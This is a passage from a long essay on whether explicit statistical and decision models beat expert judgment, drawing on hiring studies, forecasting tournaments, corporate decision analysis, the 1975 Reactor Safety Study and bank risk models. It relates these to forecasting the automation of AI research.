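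If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, and found no sign of this in the firms that measured output. The study was observational, however, and its data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. The comparison also uses managers' averages, so some individual exceptions may have been sound.

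Judgment can improve a forecast when it is given a fixed weight. Mellers and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Blattberg and Hoch of catalogue sales and coupon use, in which the average of a statistical forecast and a manager's intuitive one was more accurate than either alone. Grove and Meehl ridiculed using both methods, since a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant, but a forecaster can average two numbers. An average with fixed weights is itself a formula, and it uses the manager's knowledge without letting him decide in each case how much weight to give it.

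If the grant-maker gave equal weight to her intuitive 60 percent and her corrected 42 percent, she would get 51 percent. Her choice between the two grants changes at 50 percent, so a slightly lower weight on her intuition would reverse it, and she has no past cases from which to set the weights. The evidence against overruling formulas is also a poor guide for forecasters who adjust their own models of AI, because it concerns formulas that had already matched or beaten experts.

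### What carries over to AI

The formulas that beat experts were based on many similar past cases, with the same inputs recorded for each and known outcomes. Forecasts of a single event in AI mostly lack such data. AI has never taken over a whole field of research, so there are no past cases to fit a formula to. Forecasters can measure some inputs, such as the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but they have to guess others, such as how well it will choose experiments.

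Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. Wittman's scale worked with impressions as inputs, and equal weights can be set without outcome data. Dawes even recommended formulas for predicting a student's eventual professional fulfilment, which nobody could measure for at least 20 years, because he thought it enough to know which inputs mattered and in which direction. But the evidence that such crude methods work comes from real outcomes, on which Wittman and Dawes could compare their formulas with experts.

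Another obstacle is that equal weights produce only a ranking. Adding up test scores and grades can show which applicant looks stronger, but a total of 1.30 is not a probability of success. A forecast of AI research needs a date or a probability. Dawes's result therefore gives more support to a grant-maker who scores a hundred proposals by a fixed rule than to one who calculates the chance of automation by 2028.

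Even a forecaster with plenty of data has to decide which past cases count as similar. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. An insurer could start from the death rate of white men aged 75, raise it because he had a damaged heart valve, and lower it because he walked five miles a day. Each figure would be correct for the group it described. An AI forecaster might use past inventions, industrial revolutions or predictions about AI, but each of these groups has far too few cases to narrow in this way.

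Forecasting AI is more like forecasting wars and political crises than like making parole decisions. Mellers and colleagues point out that analysts predicting the effects of the Syrian civil war could not observe thousands of versions of it. They could only compare it with other civil wars, which are few and differ greatly. People therefore still make most such forecasts, and algorithms help in other ways.

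Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran a tournament in which five university groups forecast hundreds of events. The Good Judgment Project won in all four years with volunteers' forecasts. Training in probability made the volunteers 6 to 11 percent more accurate, and working in teams also helped. The project also put the most accurate 2 percent, the superforecasters, in teams of their own. More than half of the improvement from these three measures came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Formulas that beat the experts they imitate also do so by removing inconsistency, so part of Meehl's lesson holds even where nobody can fit a formula.

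Algorithms were essential for combining the forecasts. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, then often moved the average further from 50 percent. This makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If two people would say 50 percent without evidence, and each finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70 percent, each has odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds gives 49 to 9, or 84 percent. If both have read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70 percent. The project therefore had no reason to adjust the forecasts of superforecaster teams, who had already shared what they knew. There is also no reason to adjust the forecasts of AI forecasters who rely on the same benchmarks. Mellers and colleagues also warn against making forecasts more extreme for events such as wars and pandemics, because the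 risk can be large even after a long period without one.

When some data is available, combining human judgment with statistics often works best. In a later tournament, one group showed forecasters a statistical prediction for questions such as the price of petrol in Nairobi, and combined the human and statistical forecasts according to their past accuracy. This was more accurate than the people alone. In forecasts of clinical trials, combining human estimates with statistics beat the statistics alone.

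Simple extrapolation needs only a series of past values, so it is possible even for events with no precedent. Before he helped lead the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock compared political experts with simple extrapolation rules. Kaufmann and Wittmann list his findings among those in which models did at least as well as people. Someone forecasting AI can make the same comparison by recording what the current trend implies before adjusting it, so that others can later see whether the adjustment helped.

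Language models are harder to classify as either formula or expert judgment. Grove and Meehl counted a computer program as mechanical if its predictions are exactly reproducible, and a language model's can be if its settings are fixed. But a language model is not an explicit model, because nobody can read the rule it uses to turn a question into a probability, or change one step of that rule. It may also lack the consistency that makes formulas useful. The conflicting probabilities that Yuan and colleagues had to reconcile came from an AI forecaster.

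Researchers can ask a language model thousands of short-term questions and soon learn how accurate it is. If it had a better record than the best human forecasters, the grant-maker would have good reason to adopt its answers to similar questions, just as a parole board has reason to adopt a formula's predictions. But she would have no comparable record of its accuracy on the automation of AI research.

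## Decision analysis in companies: what has been measured

A company deciding whether to replace its main product has made too few similar decisions to fit a formula to them. Decision analysis is a formal method for such choices. An analyst lists the options, the uncertain events and the value of each outcome, asks people who know the business for probabilities, and compares the options by expected value. Companies have paid for this service since at least the 1970s, so their experience might show whether explicit models improve one-off decisions.

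### One decision, worked through

Suppose a firm has designed a new heater. If it launches the heater and demand is strong, it will make $20 million, and if demand is weak, it will lose $12 million. Keeping the old heater brings in a certain $2 million. The managers think strong and weak demand equally likely. They could also try the new heater in one city first, and they expect such a trial to point the right way 80 percent of the time. Analysts draw the options as a tree (in millions of dollars, before the cost of the trial):

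```
 Launch now --------+-- strong demand (50%)             +20
 (worth 4.0)        +-- weak demand (50%)               -12

 Keep old heater ------ certain                          +2
 (worth 2.0)

 Run trial first ---+-- good result (50%): launch       +13.6
 (worth 7.8)        +-- bad result (50%): keep old       +2
```

Launching now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 12 = $4 million on average. To value the trial, the analyst works backwards from what the firm would do after each result. A good result raises the chance of strong demand to 80 percent, which makes launching worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 12 = $13.6 million. A bad result lowers the chance to 20 percent. Launching would lose $5.6 million on average, so the firm would keep the old heater and make $2 million. The two results are equally likely, so the average is $7.8 million.

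That is $3.8 million more than launching now, so the firm should pay up to that much for the trial. Research that could not change the decision would be worth nothing. With perfect knowledge of demand, the firm would make $20 million half the time and $2 million the other half. That average of $11 million is $7 million more than it would make by launching now, so no market research could be worth more than $7 million.

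Suppose the trial costs $1 million and one director puts the chance of strong demand at only 35 percent. By his figures, launching now would lose $0.8 million on average, and he would rather keep the old heater. But the trial is worth $4.2 million to him after subtracting its cost, so he and his colleagues can agree to run it even though they disagree about demand.

Lawrence Phillips, who has worked in the field for more than 50 years, describes a real agreement of this kind in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*. A British manufacturer earned 70 percent of its revenue from a product that had nearly killed a user. Over 11 months the board heard several presentations on a safer design and rejected any change. Phillips interviewed the managers and built a decision tree with 20 paths for the new design and 30 for the old one. When directors disputed a probability or a profit figure at the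 next meeting, a portable computer recalculated the result with their numbers. The old design came out ahead only when three changes were made together, and no director believed all three were right. The board approved the new design at that meeting.

### A billion dollars at Kodak

Ending a deadlock is useful, but one case can't show that decision analysis makes companies richer. In the best-known attempt to add up its value, *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, Clemen and Kwit (2001) used the photography company's records to estimate that the method had contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. They thought it had also encouraged careful thinking about strategy and a better understanding of risk.

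Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, later explained the calculation in a chapter of *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Kugler, Smith and colleagues, 2008). For each decision, he and Kwit took the expected value of the chosen option and subtracted the average expected value of the other options in the analysis. In the heater example, the trial is worth $6.8 million after its cost and the other two options average $3 million, so the analysis would be valued at $3.8 million.

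The true gain depends on what the managers would have done without the analysis. It was $4.8 million if they would have kept the old heater, and nothing if they would have run a trial anyway. Clemen notes that a company with a record of its original plan can subtract the value of that plan instead. Both figures are predictions from the analysis, not the projects' actual earnings.

This method will show a gain even when the analysis is worthless. James Smith and Robert Winkler explained why in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a company estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of $1 million. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be $0.85 million too high on average, and the other two will average $0.42 million too low. The Kodak method would count the $1.27 million gap as a gain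 from the analysis, even though all three options were worth the same. A hundred such decisions, with errors five times as large, would produce an imaginary gain of about $630 million.

In practice, options differ in value, so part of the predicted gain from choosing among them is real. If their true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, half of the gain is real. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates for this effect, which in that case means moving each one halfway towards the average for such projects. A company can also check for exaggeration by comparing what its chosen projects earned with what the analysts predicted.

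Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after digital cameras had destroyed most of the market for film. That doesn't refute the estimate, because Kodak might have done even worse without decision analysis. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies that use the method with similar ones that don't.

### Better decisions or happier managers

Critics doubted the value of decision analysis long before the Kodak study. Ronald Howard, who named the method, answered them in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* (1980). Some critics questioned how much it improved actual decisions. Others thought that breaking a problem into parts and recombining them could distort the problem or suppress "soft" considerations. Others accepted that the method worked but feared it would make decisions with bad aims look legitimate. Howard took these concerns seriously but still judged decision analysis the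 most effective decision-making method anyone had proposed.

Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as effective. Schilling, Oeser and Schaub (2007), in *How Effective Are Decision Analyses*, separate the quality of the decision process, the model's results (output) and the long-term consequences (outcome). They tested measures of process and output in six case studies. For output, they compared group members' preferences before and after the analysis to see whether it had brought the members closer to agreement. But a group can converge on a bad option, which would show only in the outcome.

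Clemen calls a method strongly effective if its users get more of what they want in the long run. He calls it weakly effective if it leads to choices that informed judges prefer before anyone knows the consequences. He counted his own Kodak calculation only as evidence of weak effectiveness, and wrote that "virtually no research" had compared the strong effectiveness of decision analysis with that of other methods. If so, Howard had no such comparison to support his verdict 28 years earlier.

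The nearest evidence Clemen could cite came from medicine. In two studies, decision analysis influenced people's choices about hepatitis B and treatment for an irregular heartbeat, but the researchers did not follow their health afterwards. In another, doctors who used it informally to interpret images of kidney lesions diagnosed them more accurately. They worked from old records of patients whose true condition the researchers already knew. Clemen proposed clinical trials that would randomly assign patients to different ways of making a treatment decision and then track their health. He also suggested following retiring employees and entrepreneurs for years, or running business games in which teams using different decision methods compete for simulated profits.

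Douglas Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson, both consultants, took up Clemen's call in *Analysis Placebos* (2009). They compare some popular methods to brandy, which makes a freezing climber feel warmer while he loses heat faster. They cite experiments in which gathering more information, or discussing a decision with others, kept raising people's confidence after it had stopped improving their decisions. A manager's satisfaction with an analysis is therefore poor evidence that it worked.

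Hubbard and Samuelson's best example is a 2007 test of the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare options in pairs and software turns the comparisons into scores. Teams chose applicants for college admission, and the researchers already knew which choices were best. Teams using the process chose no better than the others, and some chose worse, but the teams using it were more satisfied with the result. The test shows that satisfaction can rise without any gain in accuracy, but it was one artificial task, as Hubbard and Samuelson admit, and the process differs from decision analysis with probabilities and expected values.

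Phillips considers a model good enough when it produces no new insights and the decision-maker no longer feels uneasy. In the early 1980s he helped Robb Wilmot, the head of Britain's largest computer company, decide how to spend £200 million on alternatives to mainframe computers. Wilmot tried one assumption after another in the model, then suddenly announced that he knew what to do. Phillips never learned what Wilmot decided and thinks it doesn't matter.

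The first sign is close to Hodges's view that people should judge a model they cannot test by the ideas it yields. A placebo would also produce the second, so Wilmot's relief is not evidence that he learned something valuable, though he may have.

Hubbard and Samuelson do think results have shown that some methods work. Their most relevant evidence is from more than a hundred NASA missions, where Monte Carlo simulations and models built on past missions forecast costs, delays and the risk of failure better than the project's own scientists and engineers, who had graded risks on a simple scale. This evidence comes from a book by Hubbard, who sells advice on such methods. The analysts also combined several techniques, including historical data, so the comparison can't show how much the simulations themselves contributed. Nor did it measure whether NASA made better decisions because of the forecasts.

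The hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues showed that companies can measure results directly, but the firms it covered made thousands of similar hires and saw the result of each within months. A company that replaces its main product once a decade would have to pool its experience with that of many other companies to measure results this way. Even a sound choice often turns out badly. The heater firm would lose money half the time if it launched at once, although launching is better than keeping the old heater.

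### When splitting a question helps

Researchers have found it easier to test the method's central step, decomposition. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, put up to five questions to 151 students. Half the students in each class answered directly. The others estimated parts that the researchers then combined. To estimate how many Americans had dropped out of high school in 1969, for example, they gave the population, the share of people in education, the share of those in high school and the share of those who dropped out. The table shows the factor by which the median answer was wrong, first for direct and then for split questions:

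| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Splitting the questions made the answers worse in only one of 13 comparisons, and it helped most on the questions the students knew least about. But the benefit varied widely. On the tobacco question, splitting cut the error by a factor of about 50 in one group and by less than half in another, with about 25 students answering each version. The students were also given the steps, whereas people who forecast AI almost always devise their own. In a small side test, 11 students who devised their own steps did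 worse than 11 who were given them, though the difference could have been due to chance.

MacGregor and Armstrong reported that, in their 1994 experiment, splitting an estimate into parts typically made it about twenty times more accurate for very large, unfamiliar numbers, and others have repeated that figure. But they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other, so a fall from 46 to 7 counts as 39. Dividing instead gives a gain of between six- and sevenfold in that case and a median gain of about fourfold, which is still large. For smaller numbers, splitting usually made estimates worse. The estimate of Argentine immigrants went so badly wrong because people were as unsure of the parts as of the answer itself.

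People in this experiment were far too confident whether they answered a question directly or split it into parts, but splitting made them slightly less overconfident. Those who answered directly expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, and 11 percent were. Those who answered in parts expected 33 percent, and 9 percent were. Working through the parts may have shown them how little they knew.

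Decomposition also improves forecasts of real data under the right conditions. *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, by Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, splits yearly figures such as car accidents and computer sales into parts driven by different pressures. Road deaths, for example, depend on the amount of traffic, which tends to grow, and on deaths per mile, which tend to fall. Splitting cut the error by more than half for nine series that fully or partly met the researchers' conditions for using the method, but made little difference for the three that did not. *Golden rule of forecasting*, a 2015 review by Armstrong, Green and Graefe, puts the average reduction in error from all kinds of decomposition at 35 percent across the nine papers that reported its size. J. Scott Armstrong, who recommended the technique for decades, wrote or co-wrote all four of these works, so similar results from researchers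 without that history would strengthen the evidence.

These gains are weak evidence that splitting helped with the grant-maker's question about AI research. Her two answers, 60 and 34 percent, differ by less than a factor of two, so splitting did not correct an enormous error like the one for tobacco. The parts were also not clearly easier to judge than the whole question. The same doubt applies to estimates with more steps, such as Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

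The way an analyst divides up the possibilities can also change the probabilities people give. Clemen describes experiments in which people judged how likely a stock index was to close within various ranges, and their answers depended heavily on which ranges the researchers had listed. People seem to start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance and then adjust too little. If so, someone asked whether AI research will be automated by the end of 2028 would start from 50 percent. The same person would start from 40 percent if the choices were 2027 or earlier, 2028, 2029, 2030, and after 2030, and from 25 percent if the choices were 2028 or earlier, 2029, 2030, and after 2030. Clemen and his colleague Craig Fox suggest asking the question with several different divisions. If the answers differ, the analyst knows that the tree's divisions have affected the probabilities.

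Splitting an estimate into parts might help more with very rare events. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that a tiny number can be as hard to grasp as a huge one. Their example is the chance that an American will die of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. They did not test any such numbers. An engineer with no feel for a risk of one in 100 million may still know how often a valve sticks, but will also have to work out whether the same cause could make several valves stick.

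## The Reactor Safety Study and the odds of a nuclear accident

By 1975, American power reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. That record was too short to show that meltdowns were rare, since even if each reactor had a 1 in 67 chance of melting down every year, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Engineers knew much more about how often pumps and valves fail. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of 60 people who spent three years using such failure rates to calculate the chance of a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its serial number. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how likely accidents are and how much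 harm they would do.

### One in a million, or one in 400 trillion

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the commission's historian (Wellock, 2021), describes earlier estimates, which relied mostly on judgment and differed widely. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, it put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor-year. In the mid-1960s a contractor with very little operating data could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate combined data with judgment and put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The agency's staff considered these figures useless, and the agency did not publish them.

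Manufacturers were even more confident. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. One of the critics had allowed for causes that could disable several safety devices at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

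### How the trees work

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a later failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has a small leak once in 100 years. Either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water. If both fail and the core melts, a sealed building may still contain the radioactivity.

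```
 EVENT TREE
 Leak --------------+-- cooling works ---------------------- no melt
 (1 in 100 a year)  |
                    +-- cooling fails --+-- building holds - small release
                        (1 in 10,000)   |   (9 in 10)

+-- building fails - large release

(1 in 10)
 FAULT TREE
 Cooling fails ---- AND ----+-- pump A fails (1 in 100)
 (1 in 10,000)              +-- pump B fails (1 in 100)
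```

Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 and gets 1 in 10,000. If the loss of either pump were enough, she would add the two chances and get about 1 in 50. The chance of a melt is 1 in 100 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million a year, and the chance of a large release is 1 in 10 million. For a real plant, analysts draw thousands of such paths and add up the chances of those that end in a melt.

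The multiplication assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic who leaves the valves on both of them shut. The chance of losing both is now

$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108$$

or about 1 in 925. That is eleven times the first figure, and it raises the chance of a melt from one in a million to one in 93,000. Adding a third pump would make the first calculation a hundred times more reassuring. But if the mechanic would shut that pump's valve too, the chance of losing all the pumps would fall by only 7 percent.

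The grant-maker's three steps also had a shared cause, the pace of AI progress, and allowing for it raised her answer only from 34 to 42 percent. Ignoring a shared cause can produce a far larger error when the individual events are rare. Two failures that each have a 1 in 100 chance will coincide 1 time in 10,000 if they are unrelated and 1 time in 100 if they always happen together. Banks that treated mortgage defaults as nearly independent before 2008 made the same mistake.

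### The reactor and the meteorite

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. They expected most melts to kill nobody. To estimate the deaths from the others, they worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They put the chance of an accident with ten or more deaths at one in 3 million per reactor-year. The worst case they reported was 3,300 deaths, with a chance of about one in a billion.

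The executive summary compared these figures with other hazards in the United States:

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

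The table in the Reactor Safety Study's summary made reactors appear only as dangerous as meteorites, partly because it left out deaths that came long after an accident. This omission made reactors look safer but didn't affect the figure for meteorites, whose victims die at once. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which comes to about 5,000 over thirty years. The table also compared aircraft crashes, which people can count, with reactor accidents, whose risk the team had to calculate.

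The comparison of nuclear risks with everyday ones was part of the plan before the team had any results. According to Wellock, James Ramey, an Atomic Energy Commission member and passionate supporter of nuclear power, had added a section for it, which became the executive summary. Ramey also joked that he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life.

### What the Lewis committee found

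After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it and others were new to it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended wider use of it, but found that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty of the results. The team had claimed its probabilities were right to within a factor of five. The reviewers were sure this range was too narrow, but could not say how wide it should be.

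The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which probably made reactors look safer than they were. But it had also given operators little credit for improvising during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous. The team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, many of which lacked a device that cut the calculated chance of one type of meltdown by a factor of ten.

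The harshest criticism concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. The team gave one rod a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together. If rods fail independently, it is one in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred affects all the rods, it is one in a million. Instead of choosing between these figures, the team took their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

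$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

That is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and recommended giving a range when the data cannot support a single number. The study's estimate for the whole shutdown system was closer. The commission's staff recalculated it from a real case, a German reactor whose shutdown system had failed a test, and got a figure only four to five times higher than Rasmussen's.

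Seven months before the final report came out, a fire showed how much shared causes of failure matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) recounts that in March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to foam rubber while looking for air leaks with a candle. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four of the reactor's pressure relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours, and the staff kept the core cool with a pump meant for another purpose until they had repaired the valves.

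Rasmussen's team added an appendix that gave such a fire a 1 in 300 chance of ending in a melt. For the four valves, they assumed that failure was equally likely at every moment and took five and a half hours as the average time to failure. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves had failed because the tank that supplied all four had run out of air. By the team's reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol would have about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

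The reviewers did not object to using judgment for the individual steps. They noted that experienced people can estimate some probabilities very well, as racetrack odds show, and that nobody on the team had simply guessed the overall chance of a meltdown. They worried about steps nobody had experience with, such as the steel vessel that holds the core bursting. Most steps in a forecast of AI catastrophe are like this, because nobody has years of failure records from which to estimate them.

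The reviewers also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it properly. They complained that the team had ignored or evaded some valid criticism, and thought the executive summary described the report poorly and had encouraged people to misuse the report. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience had already established.

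The industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's risk estimates were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Lewis agreed on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that Rasmussen's findings might be right, but said there was no way to tell.

The commission accepted the committee's findings on 18 January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It told its staff to send out copies of the study only with the Lewis report attached. The staff could still use the study's method to compare accident paths or designs, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly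 on its probabilities.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. In a short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Wellock writes that probabilistic risk assessment had been discredited two months earlier, but the accident revived interest in it because Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk.

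Other people had noticed the study's prediction before the accident, which makes it more convincing than one found afterwards among the thousands of accident paths the study covered. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the study had identified small leaks, human error and events that force a reactor to shut down as important risks, but that regulators had not changed their research or rules enough to reflect this. Regulators had worried mainly about the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

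The study had also led to at least one repair. The largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one of the two reactors was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By the time the Lewis committee reported, engineers had dealt with the problem in the reactors it affected. They needed only the study's ranking of risks to do this, not its figure of one in 20,000, and the ranking would have been the same if every probability had been five times too low. This is a clear case of a model succeeding as a thinking tool, and it meets the test of producing a finding that people can check without trusting the output. But a ranking can be wrong if the errors are uneven, and the reviewers doubted that fires and earthquakes belonged as low as the study had placed them.

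American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. If the study's main estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one by then was 2 percent. At one per 4,000, the top of the team's stated range, it was 10 percent. The accident was surprising at either rate, but a single event is not enough to refute the estimate.

The number was higher than its makers had expected. In 1973, before doing much of the work, Rasmussen had told the commissioners to expect about one in a million. The draft report of 1974 put the chance of a melt at one in 17,000, and Wellock credits it with ending the belief that the chance was one in a million. The two figures do not describe quite the same event, because Rasmussen's early guess was for a melt that seriously harmed the public. The study raised the estimate for melts in general, but the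 final report put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths below one in a million.

### How regulators used the method

By 1982 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Nunzio Palladino, considered the method important for reviewing licences, writing rules, judging new designs and deciding what to inspect. The commission also took more care to check its studies, and in 1989 it set up a committee of American and foreign experts to review the original study's successor, NUREG-1150, before relying on it in its policy on severe accidents. The commission now uses the method to grade equipment problems and near misses from green to red, as the Union of Concerned Scientists describes. According to its own history of the method, it combines the resulting probabilities with engineering judgment.

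Near misses provide useful evidence that complete disasters do not. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance, engineers will see the first two together about a hundred times for every accident. But a shared cause can produce all three failures without any of these near misses first.

In June 1985, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned within about 20 minutes, several of them from shared causes. A relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. Two operators ran to locked rooms in the basement and restarted the pumps by hand. The incident supported both of the Lewis committee's main doubts about the calculations, since failures occurred together more often than they would if they were independent, and people prevented a disaster in a way that is hard to represent in a tree.

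According to Astral Codex Ten, the rate of nuclear incidents, large and small, fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, as plants applied the lessons of risk assessment. This decline doesn't show how much the models contributed, because plants also changed their training, equipment and management in response to the accidents.

The Union of Concerned Scientists still objected that plant risk studies assumed ageing did no damage, reactor vessels could not fail and workers made far fewer mistakes than they really did. Yet the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had shut down because its reactor vessel had become brittle.

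### Calculated odds and actual accidents

Reactors have now run long enough for a rough check of the study's odds. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, counts nearly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide and severe accidents at five commercial reactors (three at Fukushima, one at Three Mile Island and one at Chernobyl). It also cites Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, who told the US Senate that a broader definition of core damage could make the rate as high as 1 in 1,400 reactor-years.

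| Basis | Rate per reactor-year | Accidents in 15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before the study | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 |
| Rasmussen's team | 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 |
| Record, counting each plant once | 1 in 5,000 | 3 |
| Record, counting each reactor | 1 in 3,000 | 5 |
| Record, Cochran's broader definition | 1 in 1,400 | 11 |

If the true rate were one in 20,000, there would have been a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents. Treating the three Fukushima reactors as independent accidents gives only about a 0.1 percent chance of five or more, but that calculation is wrong because the same wave struck all three. The record is just inside Rasmussen's factor of five if accidents are counted by plant, just outside it if they are counted by reactor, and far outside it on Cochran's definition. So the Lewis committee was probably right that the range was too narrow.

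The comparison is unfair to Rasmussen's team in one way, since they studied two types of American reactor and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different type. In the United States, the only core melt in about 4,000 reactor-years of commercial operation since the study was at Three Mile Island. If the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, there was an 18 percent chance of at least one core melt in that time, so the American record alone gives no strong reason to reject the estimate.

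The first row of the table matters most for whether models improve on judgment. On the worldwide count by plant, the study's figure was too low by a factor of four, while the experts' figure of one in a million was too low by a factor of 200. Even if the experts meant only accidents that spread a lot of radioactivity, Chernobyl and Fukushima would make their figure more than a hundred times too low. An explicit model with serious mistakes came much closer to the record than expert opinion did, at least for core melts.

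The estimates of harm look worse. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* puts the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion, or about $55 billion for each of the three reactors. The largest loss in Rasmussen's study was $14 billion, roughly $60 billion in 2011 prices, and his team gave it a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year. The two totals may not cover the same costs, but a loss close to that worst case occurred within 15,000 reactor-years. At least 573 people also died as a result of the evacuation, which Rasmussen's summary mentions only as a way of moving people out of danger.

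In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima plant's connection to the power grid and sent a 14-metre wave over its sea walls. The backup generators had started, but the water flooded them, so the cooling pumps stopped. An analyst who had multiplied the chance of losing the grid by the chance of losing the generators, as if the two were independent, would have got a tiny probability. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had listed floods and tsunamis among the events that could disable several safety systems at once. They doubted that anyone could calculate all the ways this might happen, so they advised plants to defend against each cause directly. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had considered building walls high enough to stop such a wave but decided against it.

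## Financial risk models before the 2008 crisis

Banks seemed better placed to judge risk than nuclear engineers, who had to estimate the odds of an accident that had hardly ever happened. Banks had daily records of their gains and losses, and records of which borrowers had failed to repay. Two models built on such records became notorious after American house prices fell and the losses brought the global banking system close to collapse in autumn 2008.

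### A limit for ordinary days

The first model, value-at-risk, estimates the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a given share of days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $23 million at the 99 percent level, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Banks developed the measure in the early 1990s, and regulators adopted it to decide how much capital a bank needed to absorb trading losses.

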